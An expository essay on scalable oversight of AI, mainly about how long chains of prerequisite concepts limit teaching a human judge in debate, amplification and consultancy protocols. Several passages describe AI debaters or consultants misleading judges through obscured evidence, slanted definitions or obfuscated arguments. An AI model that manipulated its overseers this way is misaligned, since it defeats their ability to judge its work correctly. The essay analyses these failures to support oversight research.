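# Long prerequisite chains as a limit on teaching the human judge of an AI's argument

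## How a human judge oversees an AI's argument

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for their supervisors to assess unaided. Most proposed solutions are oversight protocols, fixed procedures that a weaker overseer uses to evaluate a stronger AI system's work. In several of the best-known protocols, the overseer is a human judge who rules on an argument about a problem rather than solving it. The argument may well use concepts that are new to the judge and need explaining. Many can be explained in a few sentences, but others rest on a long sequence of earlier concepts that the judge would have to learn first, such as the contents of a physics degree, which nobody could learn in twenty minutes.

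### Why ordinary ratings stop working

Companies train AI assistants partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those scores, and training pushes the first model toward answers that score well. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) points out that when raters can't, training rewards answers that merely sound true.

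On many tasks, human raters are already less accurate than AI models. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 420 people, recruited online, on knowledge, fact-finding, reading long documents and detecting deception. The raters' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time, while GPT-5-mini, which was never OpenAI's strongest model, was right 68.9% of the time. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. For the questions on which the model was least confident, the researchers then showed raters its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but mostly because people accepted suggestions that happened to be correct. The help made no significant difference on questions the model got wrong, which are the ones an overseer needs to catch.

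*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranks tasks by how hard they are to supervise. A person can demonstrate the easiest ones. For harder tasks, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, the person can't demonstrate the task but can still recognise success. For still harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. An AI could be trained to point out flaws, but the person may also find it hard to judge an alleged flaw or the objections to it. The paper proposes continuing this exchange of criticisms and replies until it reaches something a person can decide.

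### Debate

In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. Each receives the same question and states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks as the winner the debater who said the most useful true thing. Training then reinforces the behavior that won.

Irving and his co-authors illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans his way. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears a full survey of beaches, prices and temperatures. Each debater has a reason to attack the weakest point in the other's case, so a single line of argument can stand in for the enormous tree of arguments the debaters could have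 had.

A mathematical version of this replaces the human with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. By checking a single AI's answers, such an algorithm can handle the class of problems called NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. With two perfect debaters, it can handle PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE includes NP and is widely believed to be much larger. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy. With human judges, debate depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as an empirical question.

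### Iterated amplification and factored cognition

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, consider a person who cannot answer a hard question but can break it into easier ones. The person writes subquestions one at a time, a copy of the current AI answers each, and the person combines the replies into an answer to the original question. The AI then trains on that answer so that it can produce similar ones in a single step, and the improved AI helps the person with harder questions. Another model learns to imitate the person's choices, so the person does not have to take part every time.

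One of their examples is the choice between two designs for a city's transit system. The human might ask which design is more useful, what each would cost and what could go wrong, and a copy of the AI could split the cost question into construction, maintenance and disruption. The human sees subquestions and short replies, and decides what to ask and how to combine the replies into an answer, without anyone declaring a winner.

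The more general idea is factored cognition, which means splitting a hard task among many workers, each of whom sees only a small part. *Factored Cognition*, a project page from the research organisation Ought, presents it as a thought experiment. A person has fifteen minutes to answer a question and may hand out up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, who also get fifteen minutes each. If every copy also has 100 assistants of its own, the total comes to about 2,500 hours of thought, more than a full working year, yet no one has worked for more than fifteen minutes. It is an open question whether a year of thought divided this way can replace a year of study.

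In the original experiments, Christiano and colleagues used five algorithmic puzzles, with a hand-written program in place of the human, and they say the results provide no evidence on whether people can break up real problems. Xu and colleagues offer a little evidence from people. They had GPT-5-mini split questions into subtasks and pass the doubtful ones to human raters. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on reading comprehension and by 18 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but did not change on detecting deception. Each figure is based on about thirty questions or fewer, so the direction is more informative than the size.

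### Consultancy

In consultancy, one AI argues to the judge without an opponent. In the version Michael and colleagues used, the judge sees a question with two possible answers, and the experimenters randomly assign the consultant one to defend, so it argues for the wrong answer half the time. The judge reads its case, asks questions, states how likely each answer seems and decides when to stop. The researchers meant this as a worst-case model of RLHF and a baseline for debate to beat. It is also fairly close to how most people encounter an AI's argument, since they question one system and make up their own minds.

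Michael and his co-authors tested debate and consultancy with human debaters who had read a science-fiction story and judges who had not. Judges were right 84% of the time after debate and 74% after consultancy, but the difference disappeared when GPT-4 did the arguing. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 507 people, on scientific and technological developments that few lay people know about. Debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy barely changed it (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Debate helped, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% that judges would get by guessing between two answers.

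Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, reasonably object that when debate beats consultancy in these comparisons, the result shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) removes that handicap by using a version of consultancy that doesn't force the AI to defend a false answer, so the remaining disadvantage is the lack of a critic.

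### Where teaching comes in

In any of these protocols, an AI will eventually use a term that the judge doesn't know. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, which the debaters narrow down to a claim about "the left adjoint of a forgetful functor". The judge can ask what that means, learn enough from an AI's explanation to follow the claim, and then return to the argument and rule. Courts do something similar when an expert witness explains a technical point to a jury.

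An AI can teach the judge a concept instead of only defining it. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) describes a model teaching a person one of its own concepts, such as a chess idea that no human player has. The model gives examples and uses quizzes to find gaps in the person's understanding. The person is then tested on whether they can predict how the concept applies to positions they have not seen.

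The AI systems that teach the judge may mislead them. In consultancy, the teacher is the system under judgment, which argues for a particular ruling. In debate, the teacher is that system or its opponent, and both argue to win, though each can attack the other's explanation. In amplification, the person asks copies of the model being trained, and an error in the model may appear in every copy. If the judge has no other source, a slightly slanted definition could make a false step look valid.

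Michael and his co-authors traced 52% of the errors in their human consultancies to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that consultancy did less to favour truth over falsehood than letting the judge answer alone. They say the question-and-answer exchange made the judge easier to manipulate. Their judge was a small AI model working on grade-school arithmetic problems, so the result may not carry over to people.

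UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has outlined what a developer would have to show to rely on debate. One requirement is that the debate does not reward obfuscated arguments, which have many plausible steps and a flaw that no participant can locate. Another is "good human input", meaning that the judges' rulings, or a model's simulation of them, favour correct answers reliably enough. A judge who misunderstands a key term can cause this second requirement to fail even if the debaters play perfectly.

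### Prerequisites, lemmas and black boxes

Suppose a couple wants to know which of two home loans will cost them less. The argument depends on compound interest, which they cannot learn without knowing percentages, which in turn require multiplication. A prerequisite is a concept or skill that a person must have before they can learn another. Multiplication, percentages and compound interest form a prerequisite chain, in which each concept is a prerequisite of the next. Most concepts have more than one prerequisite, so a full description requires a prerequisite graph, which contains all the concepts needed to learn a target concept, with an arrow from each prerequisite to every concept that requires it.

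The argument includes the claim that the second loan costs £40 less a month. This is a lemma, an intermediate claim that one can state, teach and check separately and then use in a larger argument. The couple might check it with an online calculator. They trust the calculator to give the right payment for any amount, rate and term, but they don't know what formula it uses. The formula is a black box for them, which means they use it only through its stated properties, without knowing why those hold.

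A judge can do the same with the functors. Suppose both debaters accept that the functor in dispute is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that there is only one such forgetful functor, and that it has only one left adjoint. Then there is only one functor of the kind in dispute, and anyone can see that without knowing what a functor is. Irving and colleagues expected this procedure to make readers uneasy, and they concede that much human reasoning uses concepts that nobody knows how to handle so mechanically. The judge has to understand those concepts, which takes time.

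### The time budget

A judge's time budget is the number of hours the judge can spend on one ruling, learning included. In experiments it has been small. The debates that Carro and her co-authors showed their judges ran to at most about 600 words. Michael's team let judges choose when to stop but charged them for carrying on, with the score

$$S = \log_2(p) - 0.05\,t$$

where $p$ is the probability the judge finally gives to the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge extended the session. At that price, moving from 80% to 83% confidence in the right answer only just pays for one more round. Paid rating work is quicker still. The raters in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) got through 14.2 items an hour, a little over four minutes each.

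Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) showed in *Debate is efficient with your time* that a judge can rule correctly on a computation of $s$ elementary logical steps by inspecting at most $\log_2(s) + 3$ bits of the debate, or about 23 bits for a million steps. One debater writes out the whole computation, the other points to a single step as wrong, and the judge checks that step. This bound counts only what the judge reads, and leaves out the work of teaching a human what every kind of step means, which the judge in the proof already knows.

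Adding it gives a simple comparison. Let $B$ be the time budget and $r$ the time needed to follow the argument once its terms are clear. Let $M$ be the set of concepts the judge lacks, counting both the target concept and everything missing behind it, and let $t_i$ be the time it takes to learn concept $i$. Teaching fits within the budget when

$$r + \sum_{i \in M} t_i \le B.$$

This assumes that learning times simply add up, which is crude but good enough to show where the difficulty lies. For the traveller who has never heard of expedited passports, $M$ has one member and the explanation takes seconds. Ought's example of a large $M$ is the question of what a field theory looks like in which supersymmetry is spontaneously broken. Supersymmetry builds on quantum field theory, which builds on quantum mechanics and special relativity, and those need calculus and linear algebra. Students usually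 spend years at university learning that sequence. An AI can define supersymmetry in a paragraph, but a newcomer would need almost every noun in that paragraph explained.

In the human experiments on debate, judges lacked facts, most of which a sentence or two could supply. They had not read a particular story, for example, or did not know that supersonic airliners once flew commercially. The 84% and 57.6% results are therefore weak evidence about how a judge who lacks a whole chain of concepts would perform.

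Human judges can spend more time on each debate if they judge fewer of them. Irving and his co-authors suggest training a model to predict human rulings, so that people need to judge only a sample of debates. A developer who needs a few hundred human rulings instead of a million could allow days or even weeks for each, rather than minutes, but that is still well short of the years of study that the supersymmetry question requires.

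## How prerequisite chains are mapped and measured

A judge with weeks to spend on a ruling could learn some concepts in that time but not others, depending on the shape of each concept's prerequisite graph. Three quantities describe that shape: the number of concepts in the graph, the length of its longest chain, and the size of the target concept's definition when written out in full.

The written-out size is the number of basic terms in the target's definition after replacing every defined term with its own definition and repeating this until only basic terms are left.

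The written-out size can be far larger than the number of concepts because shared prerequisites are repeated. In the loan example, the definition of compound interest uses percentages and multiplication, and the definition of percentages uses multiplication again. A learner has to learn multiplication only once, so it adds one to the number of concepts, but it appears twice in the written-out definition. In a deeper graph, the repeated definitions would themselves contain repeated definitions.

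### What a learner is ready to learn next

*Exploration Space Theory* (2026) summarises knowledge space theory, which Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne developed in 1985 to describe mathematically what a person knows and could learn next. The theory starts from a list of items, such as concepts or types of problem. A knowledge state is a set of items that somebody could know without knowing any of the others on the list. Multiplication, percentages and compound interest form eight sets, but only four are states: nothing, multiplication alone, multiplication with percentages, and all three. Compound interest alone is not a state, because nobody can understand it without the other two.

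A knowledge space is a collection of states closed under union, meaning that combining any two states gives another state in the collection. If one person can know algebra without geometry, and another can know geometry without algebra, then somebody can know both. *Projections of a learning space* (2008) describes a stricter structure, the learning space, which adds two conditions. "Learning smoothness" means that a learner can get from any state to a larger one that contains it by adding one item at a time. "Learning consistency" means that knowing more never prevents someone from learning an item they could have learned while knowing less. Any prerequisite graph without loops gives a learning space.

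The outer fringe of a person's state is the set of items they could learn next. *Learning Sequences* (2008) explains the term in a discussion of ALEKS, tutoring software that uses the theory. For someone who knows only multiplication, the outer fringe contains only percentages. An AI could teach a judge the same way. It would work out the judge's current state, subtract that from the target's prerequisite graph to get the set $M$ of missing concepts, and then keep choosing lessons from the outer fringe until $M$ was empty.

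Working out a person's current state is hard because people sometimes guess correctly and sometimes slip up on things they know. Falmagne and Doignon later added a statistical model that gives each item one error rate for lucky guesses and another for careless mistakes, and uses Bayes' rule to estimate the state from a set of answers. The result is a probability, so a judge may still get credit for a concept they don't have, which makes their grasp of everything built on it unreliable.

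### Thirty concepts on ten levels

Suppose there are ten levels with three concepts on each. The definition of each concept uses all three concepts on the level below, except on the bottom level, where definitions use three basic terms that everyone knows. Suppose also that each concept takes four hours to learn, a round number that doesn't account for how much practice a real concept needs.

This structure has 30 definitions. Its longest chain contains one concept from each of the ten levels and takes 40 hours to learn. A judge who needs a single concept from the top level also needs the 27 on the levels below, and learning all 28 takes 112 hours. If the argument uses all three top concepts, the judge needs 120 hours, or three working weeks.

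For the written-out size, let $u(c)$ be the number of basic terms in the full definition of concept $c$, and count each basic term as 1. Then

$$u(c) = \sum_{p} u(p),$$

where the sum runs over the terms $p$ in the definition of $c$. A bottom-level concept has a written-out size of 3, a concept on the next level has $3 \times 3 = 9$, and one at the top has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$. Each new level adds three definitions and triples the written-out size.

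| Levels | Concepts | Longest chain | One judge, all concepts | Basic terms in a top concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 hours | 12 hours | 3 |
| 5 | 15 | 20 hours | 60 hours | 243 |
| 10 | 30 | 40 hours | 120 hours | 59,049 |
| 20 | 60 | 80 hours | 240 hours | 3,486,784,401 |

A tutor would have little choice about the order of lessons. The 30 concepts have about a billion subsets, but only 71 of them are knowledge states (sets a learner could have mastered at some point), because a learner has to finish each level before starting the next. The outer fringe, which is the set of concepts a learner is ready to learn next, never holds more than three.

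Bringing in more people doesn't shorten the judge's own study. If the judge recruits two friends and each of the three learns a different concept on the bottom level, the group covers that level in four hours. But nobody can start on the next level, because every concept there requires all three. The judge still has eight hours of bottom-level study left. The friends can save the judge those hours only by handing over their results as bare statements, for the judge to use as black boxes. If that worked on every level, the three of them could reach the top in 40 hours, the length of the longest chain. Ought's fifteen-minute workers face the same limit, since the person at the top receives only statements.

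### Replacing every term with its definition

A judge might hope to avoid the chain by having the AI replace each unfamiliar term with its definition until the argument uses only ordinary words. In the ten-level example, this seems to save time. At 200 words a minute, a judge could read the resulting 59,049 terms in about five hours, compared with 112 hours of study.

But the text would be one enormous sentence with no named parts, and it would spell out each bottom-level concept in full 6,561 times. A reader who began to recognise the repeated passages and treat each as a unit would be learning the concepts after all. The approach also becomes impractical for longer chains, since with twenty levels the same reader would need 33 years of reading without sleep.

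Real definitions can grow far more quickly. In the 1950s Nicolas Bourbaki, the pen name of a group of mostly French mathematicians, gave an abbreviated definition of the number 1 in a footnote to a treatise on set theory and suggested that the full version would take tens of thousands of symbols. Mathias (1999), in *The ineffable name of 1*, showed that it has 4,523,659,424,929 symbols, along with more than a trillion links that show which symbols belong together. It would fill over a million thousand-page books. In their 1970 edition, Bourbaki defined the ordered pair instead of treating it as a basic term, and that one change raised the length to about $2.4 \times 10^{54}$ symbols. Solovay (1998) had calculated both lengths with a computer program, replacing Mathias's earlier, higher figure of $2 \times 10^{73}$.

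Mathias traces the explosion to Bourbaki's definition of "there exists". To write "there is an $x$ such that $R$" in their system, one replaces every $x$ in the statement $R$ with a copy of $R$ plus one extra symbol. Suppose $R$ has 50 symbols and contains $x$ twice and $y$ five times. The new statement has 150 symbols and contains $y$ fifteen times. Adding "there is a $y$" then replaces each of those fifteen with a copy of the 150-symbol statement plus one extra symbol, for a total of 2,400 symbols.

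He also found a definition of 1 in the same system that needs only 176 symbols. The written-out size therefore depends on the choice of definitions as well as on the concept, and an AI could help a judge by choosing short ones.

### Removing the lemmas from a proof

Arguments also contain lemmas, and a judge might ask the AI to remove those too, so that every step follows directly from the starting assumptions. Logicians' formal proof systems include the cut rule, which lets someone prove a statement once and then use it elsewhere in the proof. Leitsch, in *On proof mining by cut-elimination*, describes removing the cuts as eliminating lemmas from proofs. Removing them is always possible in ordinary first-order logic, but it can make the proof much longer.

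*Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination* (Buss, 2012) uses a construction that clearly shows how much longer a proof can be without lemmas. Call a number reachable if you can get to it from 0 by repeatedly adding 1. The starting assumptions are that 0 is reachable and that if $x$ is reachable, so is $x + 1$. Without lemmas, a proof that $2^{100}$ is reachable has to apply the second assumption $2^{100}$ times. A shorter proof uses the lemma that adding $2^x$ to any reachable number gives another reachable number. This is true for $x = 0$, because $2^0$ is 1. If it holds for some $x$, it also holds for $x + 1$, because adding $2^x$ twice is the same as adding $2^{x+1}$. Repeating this step a hundred times proves the lemma for $x = 100$, and applying it to 0 shows that $2^{100}$ is reachable.

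Further lemmas can have the same effect on the exponent as this one has on the number. Buss shows that the lemma-free proof can be at least as large as a stack of exponentials whose height is almost the logical depth of the most complex lemma. As the stack gets taller, its value grows from 1 to 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and then a number with 19,729 digits.

Statman (1979), in *Lower bounds on Herbrand's theorem*, and Orevkov (1979), in *Lower bounds for lengthening of proofs after cut-elimination*, established that no stack of exponentials of fixed height can bound the growth in proof length when lemmas are eliminated. Orevkov gives a formula with a proof of at most 253 lines. Proving the same formula by resolution, a mechanical method whose intermediate results are limited to simple clauses, takes at least $10^{19200}$ clauses.

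Logicians built these formulas to make the growth as bad as possible, and an ordinary argument need not grow as much. But the formulas show that an AI can't always rewrite its argument without lemmas and still keep it short enough to read.

### Measurements of university courses

University catalogues are a kind of prerequisite graph, because they list the courses that students must pass before taking others. Gregory Heileman and colleagues have used two measures for such graphs. A course's blocking factor is the number of other courses that students can't take until they pass it. Its delay factor is the number of courses on the longest chain that runs through it. *Curricular Complexity Versus Quality of Computer Science Programs* (2020) gives the example of a computer science curriculum in which Calculus I has a blocking factor of 22 and a delay factor of 8.

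*Analyzing Curricular Pattern Complexity Using AI to Improve On-Time Graduation Rates* (2026) adds the two factors together to get a course's "cruciality", which would be 30 for Calculus I, and defines the complexity of a curriculum as the total over all its courses. The aim is to find the courses where failure does the most damage. Someone planning lessons for a judge would instead trace the graph backward from a target course to all its prerequisites. The delay factor still applies directly, since a judge who needs the last course in that chain of eight needs the other seven too.

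Engineering degrees can have longer chains. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) reports a chain of fourteen courses in one programme, which takes at least seven semesters to complete. *The CAPIRE Curriculum Graph* (2025) mapped 135 nodes and 209 prerequisite links in a civil engineering programme, or about one and a half links per node. That is much sparser than the ten-level example, in which every concept above the bottom level has three. The same paper found an hourglass shape, with the most important connecting courses in the middle of the degree.

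Courses are a coarse unit for measuring how much a judge has to learn. Each course contains many concepts, and a particular argument may depend on only a few of them, so a chain of eight courses overstates the amount. The course catalogue doesn't contain the information needed to work out by how much.

### Measurements of mathlib

A much finer graph exists for mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which people write proofs that a computer can check, and mathlib is its main library of definitions and theorems. Lean records everything each entry relies on, so researchers can extract the links automatically. In *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) counted 308,129 entries and 8.4 million links in the 2 February 2026 version. *TheoremGraph* (2026), which pools three later snapshots, has 351,397 entries and 9.3 million links.

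*Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) measured the written-out size of entries in an October 2025 version of Mathlib, counting each entry's proof as well as its definition. The size roughly doubles with each extra layer of dependency, and the largest entry, a result in algebraic geometry, comes to about $10^{104}$ basic terms. This is better evidence than Bourbaki's 1 that substitution is hopeless for deep concepts, because Mathlib's contributors were writing ordinary mathematics and naming things as they went along, not trying to produce bad cases.

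At almost every depth, the median entry is only about 50 to 120 tokens (words and symbols) long as its author wrote it. One entry, stating that zero is infinitesimal, takes eight tokens and has a written-out size of $3.6 \times 10^{31}$. An AI can therefore give a judge a short definition of almost anything, but the length of that definition doesn't show how much other material it depends on.

Estimates of the longest chain differ. Aksenov and colleagues put it at about 300 steps, while Li and colleagues found 84 layers of entries. Part of the difference may come from what each team counted, since Aksenov's graph has about 155,000 more entries, including some that Lean generates internally. Li and colleagues also report 153 layers when they count whole files, but some of that depth comes from how theorems are filed, because a file that needs one theorem has to import everything stored alongside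 it. They find shorter chains for definitions alone. To check a statement, Lean may have to unfold a definition into the definitions beneath it, through a median of 7 layers and at most 60. The ten deepest definitions are all in measure theory, the branch of mathematics behind modern probability.

Li and colleagues found that 43.9% of the links come from proofs rather than statements. A judge who took every theorem on trust could ignore those links, but that doesn't mean the judge could skip 43.9% of the concepts, since a concept may still be needed elsewhere.

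### What the graphs leave out

A student can learn the derivative through limits or through infinitesimals. An ordinary prerequisite graph can't show that these are alternatives, because every arrow into a concept marks something the learner must know first. A graph with both routes therefore implies that the student must learn both, while a graph with only one leaves out a route that may be shorter. Aksenov and colleagues point out that mathlib's graph has this limitation, since it records a single proof of each result even where several exist.

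Knowledge spaces can represent concepts that have alternative prerequisites. Suppose a learner can reach concept $c$ after either $a$ or $b$. Then $\{a, c\}$ and $\{b, c\}$ are both knowledge states, but their overlap, $\{c\}$, is not, because nobody can learn $c$ first. In a space derived from a prerequisite graph, the overlap of two states is always a state, so no such graph could produce this space. *Learning Sequences* aimed to extend the methods of ALEKS, which then used the more restricted kind of space, to the general kind. The useful measure for a judge is the fewest missing concepts they would have to learn to reach the target by any route. A graph with one route can only give an upper limit on that number.

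The links in mathlib are also logical, and people don't learn in logical order. In the library, $\pi$ rests on the real numbers, which the contributors built from sequences of fractions, and Li and colleagues find steps of that construction among the main crossroads of the graph. Children use $\pi$ years before they meet such sequences, if they ever do. Lean also has to spell out things that no mathematician would stop to consider. It inserts 74.2% of all the links automatically, many of them to establish what a plus sign or a zero means in a particular setting. The second most cited entry is the fact that everything equals itself. A judge already knows that, and counting such entries as lessons would make almost any concept look unteachable.

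Li and colleagues note that the graph has no place for the motivating ideas, counterexamples and analogies that mathematicians use to find their way around a subject. A proof may be much easier to follow after a particular counterexample, even if it doesn't logically depend on it. They suggest adding these "soft" links from the text of books and papers. Until someone does, a count of logical prerequisites could be too high for some concepts and too low for others.

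Student records offer a partial check on official prerequisites. *The Topology of Hardship* (2025) uses the order in which students took their courses. For each pair of courses, it estimates how likely students are to attempt the later one only after passing the earlier one. A course's blocking factor is the sum of these probabilities over all later courses. This would reveal an official prerequisite that students often manage without. But timetables and enrolment rules also affect that order, so a strong link in the records doesn't prove that anyone needed the earlier course to understand the later one.

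## How long people take to acquire expertise

The ten-level example allowed four hours for each concept, which was only a round number. Real figures come from research on experts and from tutoring software. The research adds up the hours people spent reaching a high level, which come to thousands. The software records how many attempts a student needs to learn one small skill. That takes minutes, but a long chain contains a great many small skills.

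### The ten-year claim

In 1973 the psychologists Herbert Simon and William Chase suggested that reaching grandmaster level in chess takes about a decade of intense commitment. They guessed that a master had spent between 10,000 and 50,000 hours playing or studying, and a strong club player between 1,000 and 5,000, according to *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess* (Gobet and Campitelli, 2007).

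Twenty years later, Anders Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer asked violin students at a music academy how much they had practised alone in each year since taking up the instrument, and added up the answers. *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) reports that by the age of 20, the best violinists had averaged more than 10,000 hours, the good ones about 7,800 and the least accomplished about 4,600. Ericsson and his colleagues called this kind of work deliberate practice. A teacher sets an exercise for something the student can't yet do, and the student attempts it repeatedly with immediate feedback. They concluded that differences in practice could largely account for differences in performance.

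Malcolm Gladwell's popular book *Outliers* turned this into a rule that expertise takes 10,000 hours. Ericsson and Harwell (2019) reject the rule in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*. The 1993 data contain no such threshold; the 10,000-hour figure is the average for one group of students at one age, so some of them must have practiced less. Ericsson's own estimate for winning an international piano competition was about 25,000 hours.

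Ten years isn't a minimum either. Magnus Carlsen, later world chess champion, hardly played until he was eight and became a grandmaster at thirteen.

### Two years or sixteen

Gobet and Campitelli tested the 10,000-hour estimate on 104 Argentinian chess players, from weak amateurs to grandmasters. Each player filled in a grid with the hours per week they had spent on chess in each year of their lives, both alone and with other people, including tournament games. The researchers used old rating lists to find when players had reached 2200 points, the usual mark of a master.

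The 34 chess players whose total could be worked out had needed 11,053 hours on average to become masters. The fastest took 3,016 hours and the slowest 23,608, which is about two years and sixteen years at four hours a day, every day of the year. Some players had put in more than 25,000 hours and still weren't masters. The average leaves them out, so it is too low as a forecast for a beginner.

Some of this eightfold range may be bad memory. Ericsson and Harwell cite a study in which people who estimated their past practice twice gave consistent answers only for the most recent five years. They also suspect that some of the slower players spent long periods playing socially without trying to improve. (They give the range for solitary practice as 1,612 to 14,196 hours, but those are Gobet and Campitelli's figures for practice with other people. The range for solitary practice was wider still,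 from 728 to 16,120.)

Even so, nobody in the sample came close to mastering chess in the time a judge has. Three working weeks are 120 hours, or 4% of the time the fastest player needed. *Deliberate Practice*, a review of chess studies, also puts the minimum at about 3,000 hours.

A judge in a debate about a chess position has to follow the reasons for and against a move that somebody else found, which is a different task from reaching 2200 points by finding good moves against strong opponents with the clock running. Almost all research on expertise measures how well people perform rather than how well they assess another person's argument. The 3,000 hours, like the violinists' 10,000, should therefore not be read as the time a judge needs to learn to rule soundly.

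 The figures describe what it takes to produce expert work, and a judge may need much less.

Judges also start as adults. Among Gobet and Campitelli's players, 24% of those who took up serious play by the age of twelve reached international level, compared with 1 in 55 of those who began later. Burgoyne (2019) likewise found that earlier starters reached higher peak ratings, even after allowing for experience. Talented children may start sooner, so neither result proves that adults learn chess more slowly. A late start mattered much less for reaching 2000 points, a respectable national standard, which 54.5% of the late starters and 75.6% of the early ones achieved.

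### What practice explains

If some people need eight times as much practice as others, practice can't be the only thing that separates good players from bad ones. Macnamara and colleagues pooled the results of 88 studies and calculated how much of the variance in performance, a measure of how much people differ, went along with differences in practice. They first published figures of 26% for games, 4% for education and less than 1% for professions. The same three researchers give slightly different figures after a correction, 24%, 5% and 1%, in Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*

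The last figure measures how much of the difference among professionals practice explains, not how much training they need. Suppose twenty physicists have each studied for exactly 10,000 hours, and some are better than others. Practice explains none of the variance among them, because they all did the same amount, yet none of them could have done physics without it. Hambrick and colleagues make this distinction too, and they agree that training can produce enormous gains within one person.

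Many of the studies behind the education figure compared students' hours of study with their grades. Ericsson and Harwell object that nobody can separate the work a student does for a single course from the ten or more years of schooling that came before. For a judge who lacks that schooling, those years are most of the time needed to acquire the expertise.

Ericsson and Harwell also thought that the meta-analysis had counted far too many activities as deliberate practice, such as team training and lectures. They kept only the results in which performance was reproducible, the practice aimed at improving that performance, and people practised alone or under individual supervision. Fourteen results survived, with an average correlation of 0.54 between practice and performance. Squaring this gives 29% of the variance. They then corrected for errors of measurement, assuming a reliability of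 0.6 for people's estimates of their practice and 0.8 for the performance scores (1 would mean no error):

$$\frac{0.54^2}{0.6 \times 0.8} \approx 0.61$$

Hambrick and colleagues reply that Ericsson had previously put the reliability of practice estimates at 0.7 to 0.8 or higher. If both measures have a reliability of 0.8, the result falls from 61% to 46%. They also object, with some justification, that he later rejected studies he had once cited as evidence for his theory, including some of his own.

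The dispute is about why some people end up better than others. Both sides accept that everybody needs long training, so the outcome has little bearing on a judge's time budget.

### What fills the time

Chase and Simon proposed that training takes so long because experts have to build up a large store of chunks in long-term memory. A chunk is a familiar pattern that a person can treat as one item. Most people struggle to remember more than about seven random digits, but anyone who recognises 1945 as a year can remember those four digits as one item. A chess master likewise sees a castled king as one item, while a beginner sees a king, a rook and three pawns.

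Ericsson and Chase had a college student practise memorising random digits. He improved from 7 digits to 79, but it took more than 200 hours of practice to get that good at one narrow task.

Chunks help explain why reading definitions is a poor substitute for learning a subject. A physicist reads "spontaneously broken supersymmetry" as one familiar idea. A judge who has just read a definition of each word has to hold all the definitions in mind while trying to follow the argument.

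Building a chunk takes repetition, and each repetition tends to add less than the one before. *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education* reports on pupils in Chinese classrooms who practised the same musical pitches repeatedly. They were right 65.6% of the time on the first attempt, 70.4% on the fifth and 72.7% on the thirtieth. The four attempts after the first added about twice as much accuracy as the next twenty-five. Part of the later gain may not be real, because the later averages leave out pupils who stopped early.

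People can't acquire expertise sooner by practising all day, because deliberate practice is tiring. Ericsson and Harwell describe musicians who worked up gradually from 15 or 20 minutes a day to four or five hours at the academy. Spreading practice over several days usually helps people remember more of what they practised, but it also delays the judge's ruling.

Forgetting adds to the time needed. A musician who stops playing for several years needs a long period of practice to return to a high level. Ericsson and Harwell also describe a comparison of expert pianists in which the older ones had practised for 57,739 hours on average and the younger ones for 17,927. The older group played no better, because much of their later practice had gone into keeping the skill they already had. A judge learning a long chain of prerequisites would also have to keep revising the earlier ones. The simple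 formula for the time budget leaves out this revision, because it only adds up the time needed to learn each missing concept.

### Learning one component at a time

In *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (2023), Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues analysed 27 sets of records from tutoring software, online courses and educational games, with 1.3 million attempts by nearly 7,000 students, from primary school to college. The records divide each subject into knowledge components, which are small pieces of knowledge that a student can practise separately. One example, from *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues, 2026), is knowing that "contractual capacity" means the legal ability to enter into a binding contract.

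A practice opportunity is one attempt at a task that uses the component, with immediate feedback, hints on request and the chance to try again. In simplified form, the model that Koedinger's team fitted to the records is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + bT,$$

where $p$ is the chance that a student gets the task right first time, $T$ is the number of earlier opportunities, $a$ reflects what the student knew at the start and $b$ is the gain from each opportunity. The full model lets $a$ and $b$ differ between students and between components.

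*Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the typical student started at about 65% correct and needed 7.24 opportunities to reach 80%. Students at the 25th percentile for starting knowledge needed about 13 opportunities, while those at the 75th needed about 4. When the researchers ranked students by learning rate instead, the figures were about 8 and 7. Students seemed to improve at nearly the same speed despite starting at very different levels, a regularity that astonished the researchers.

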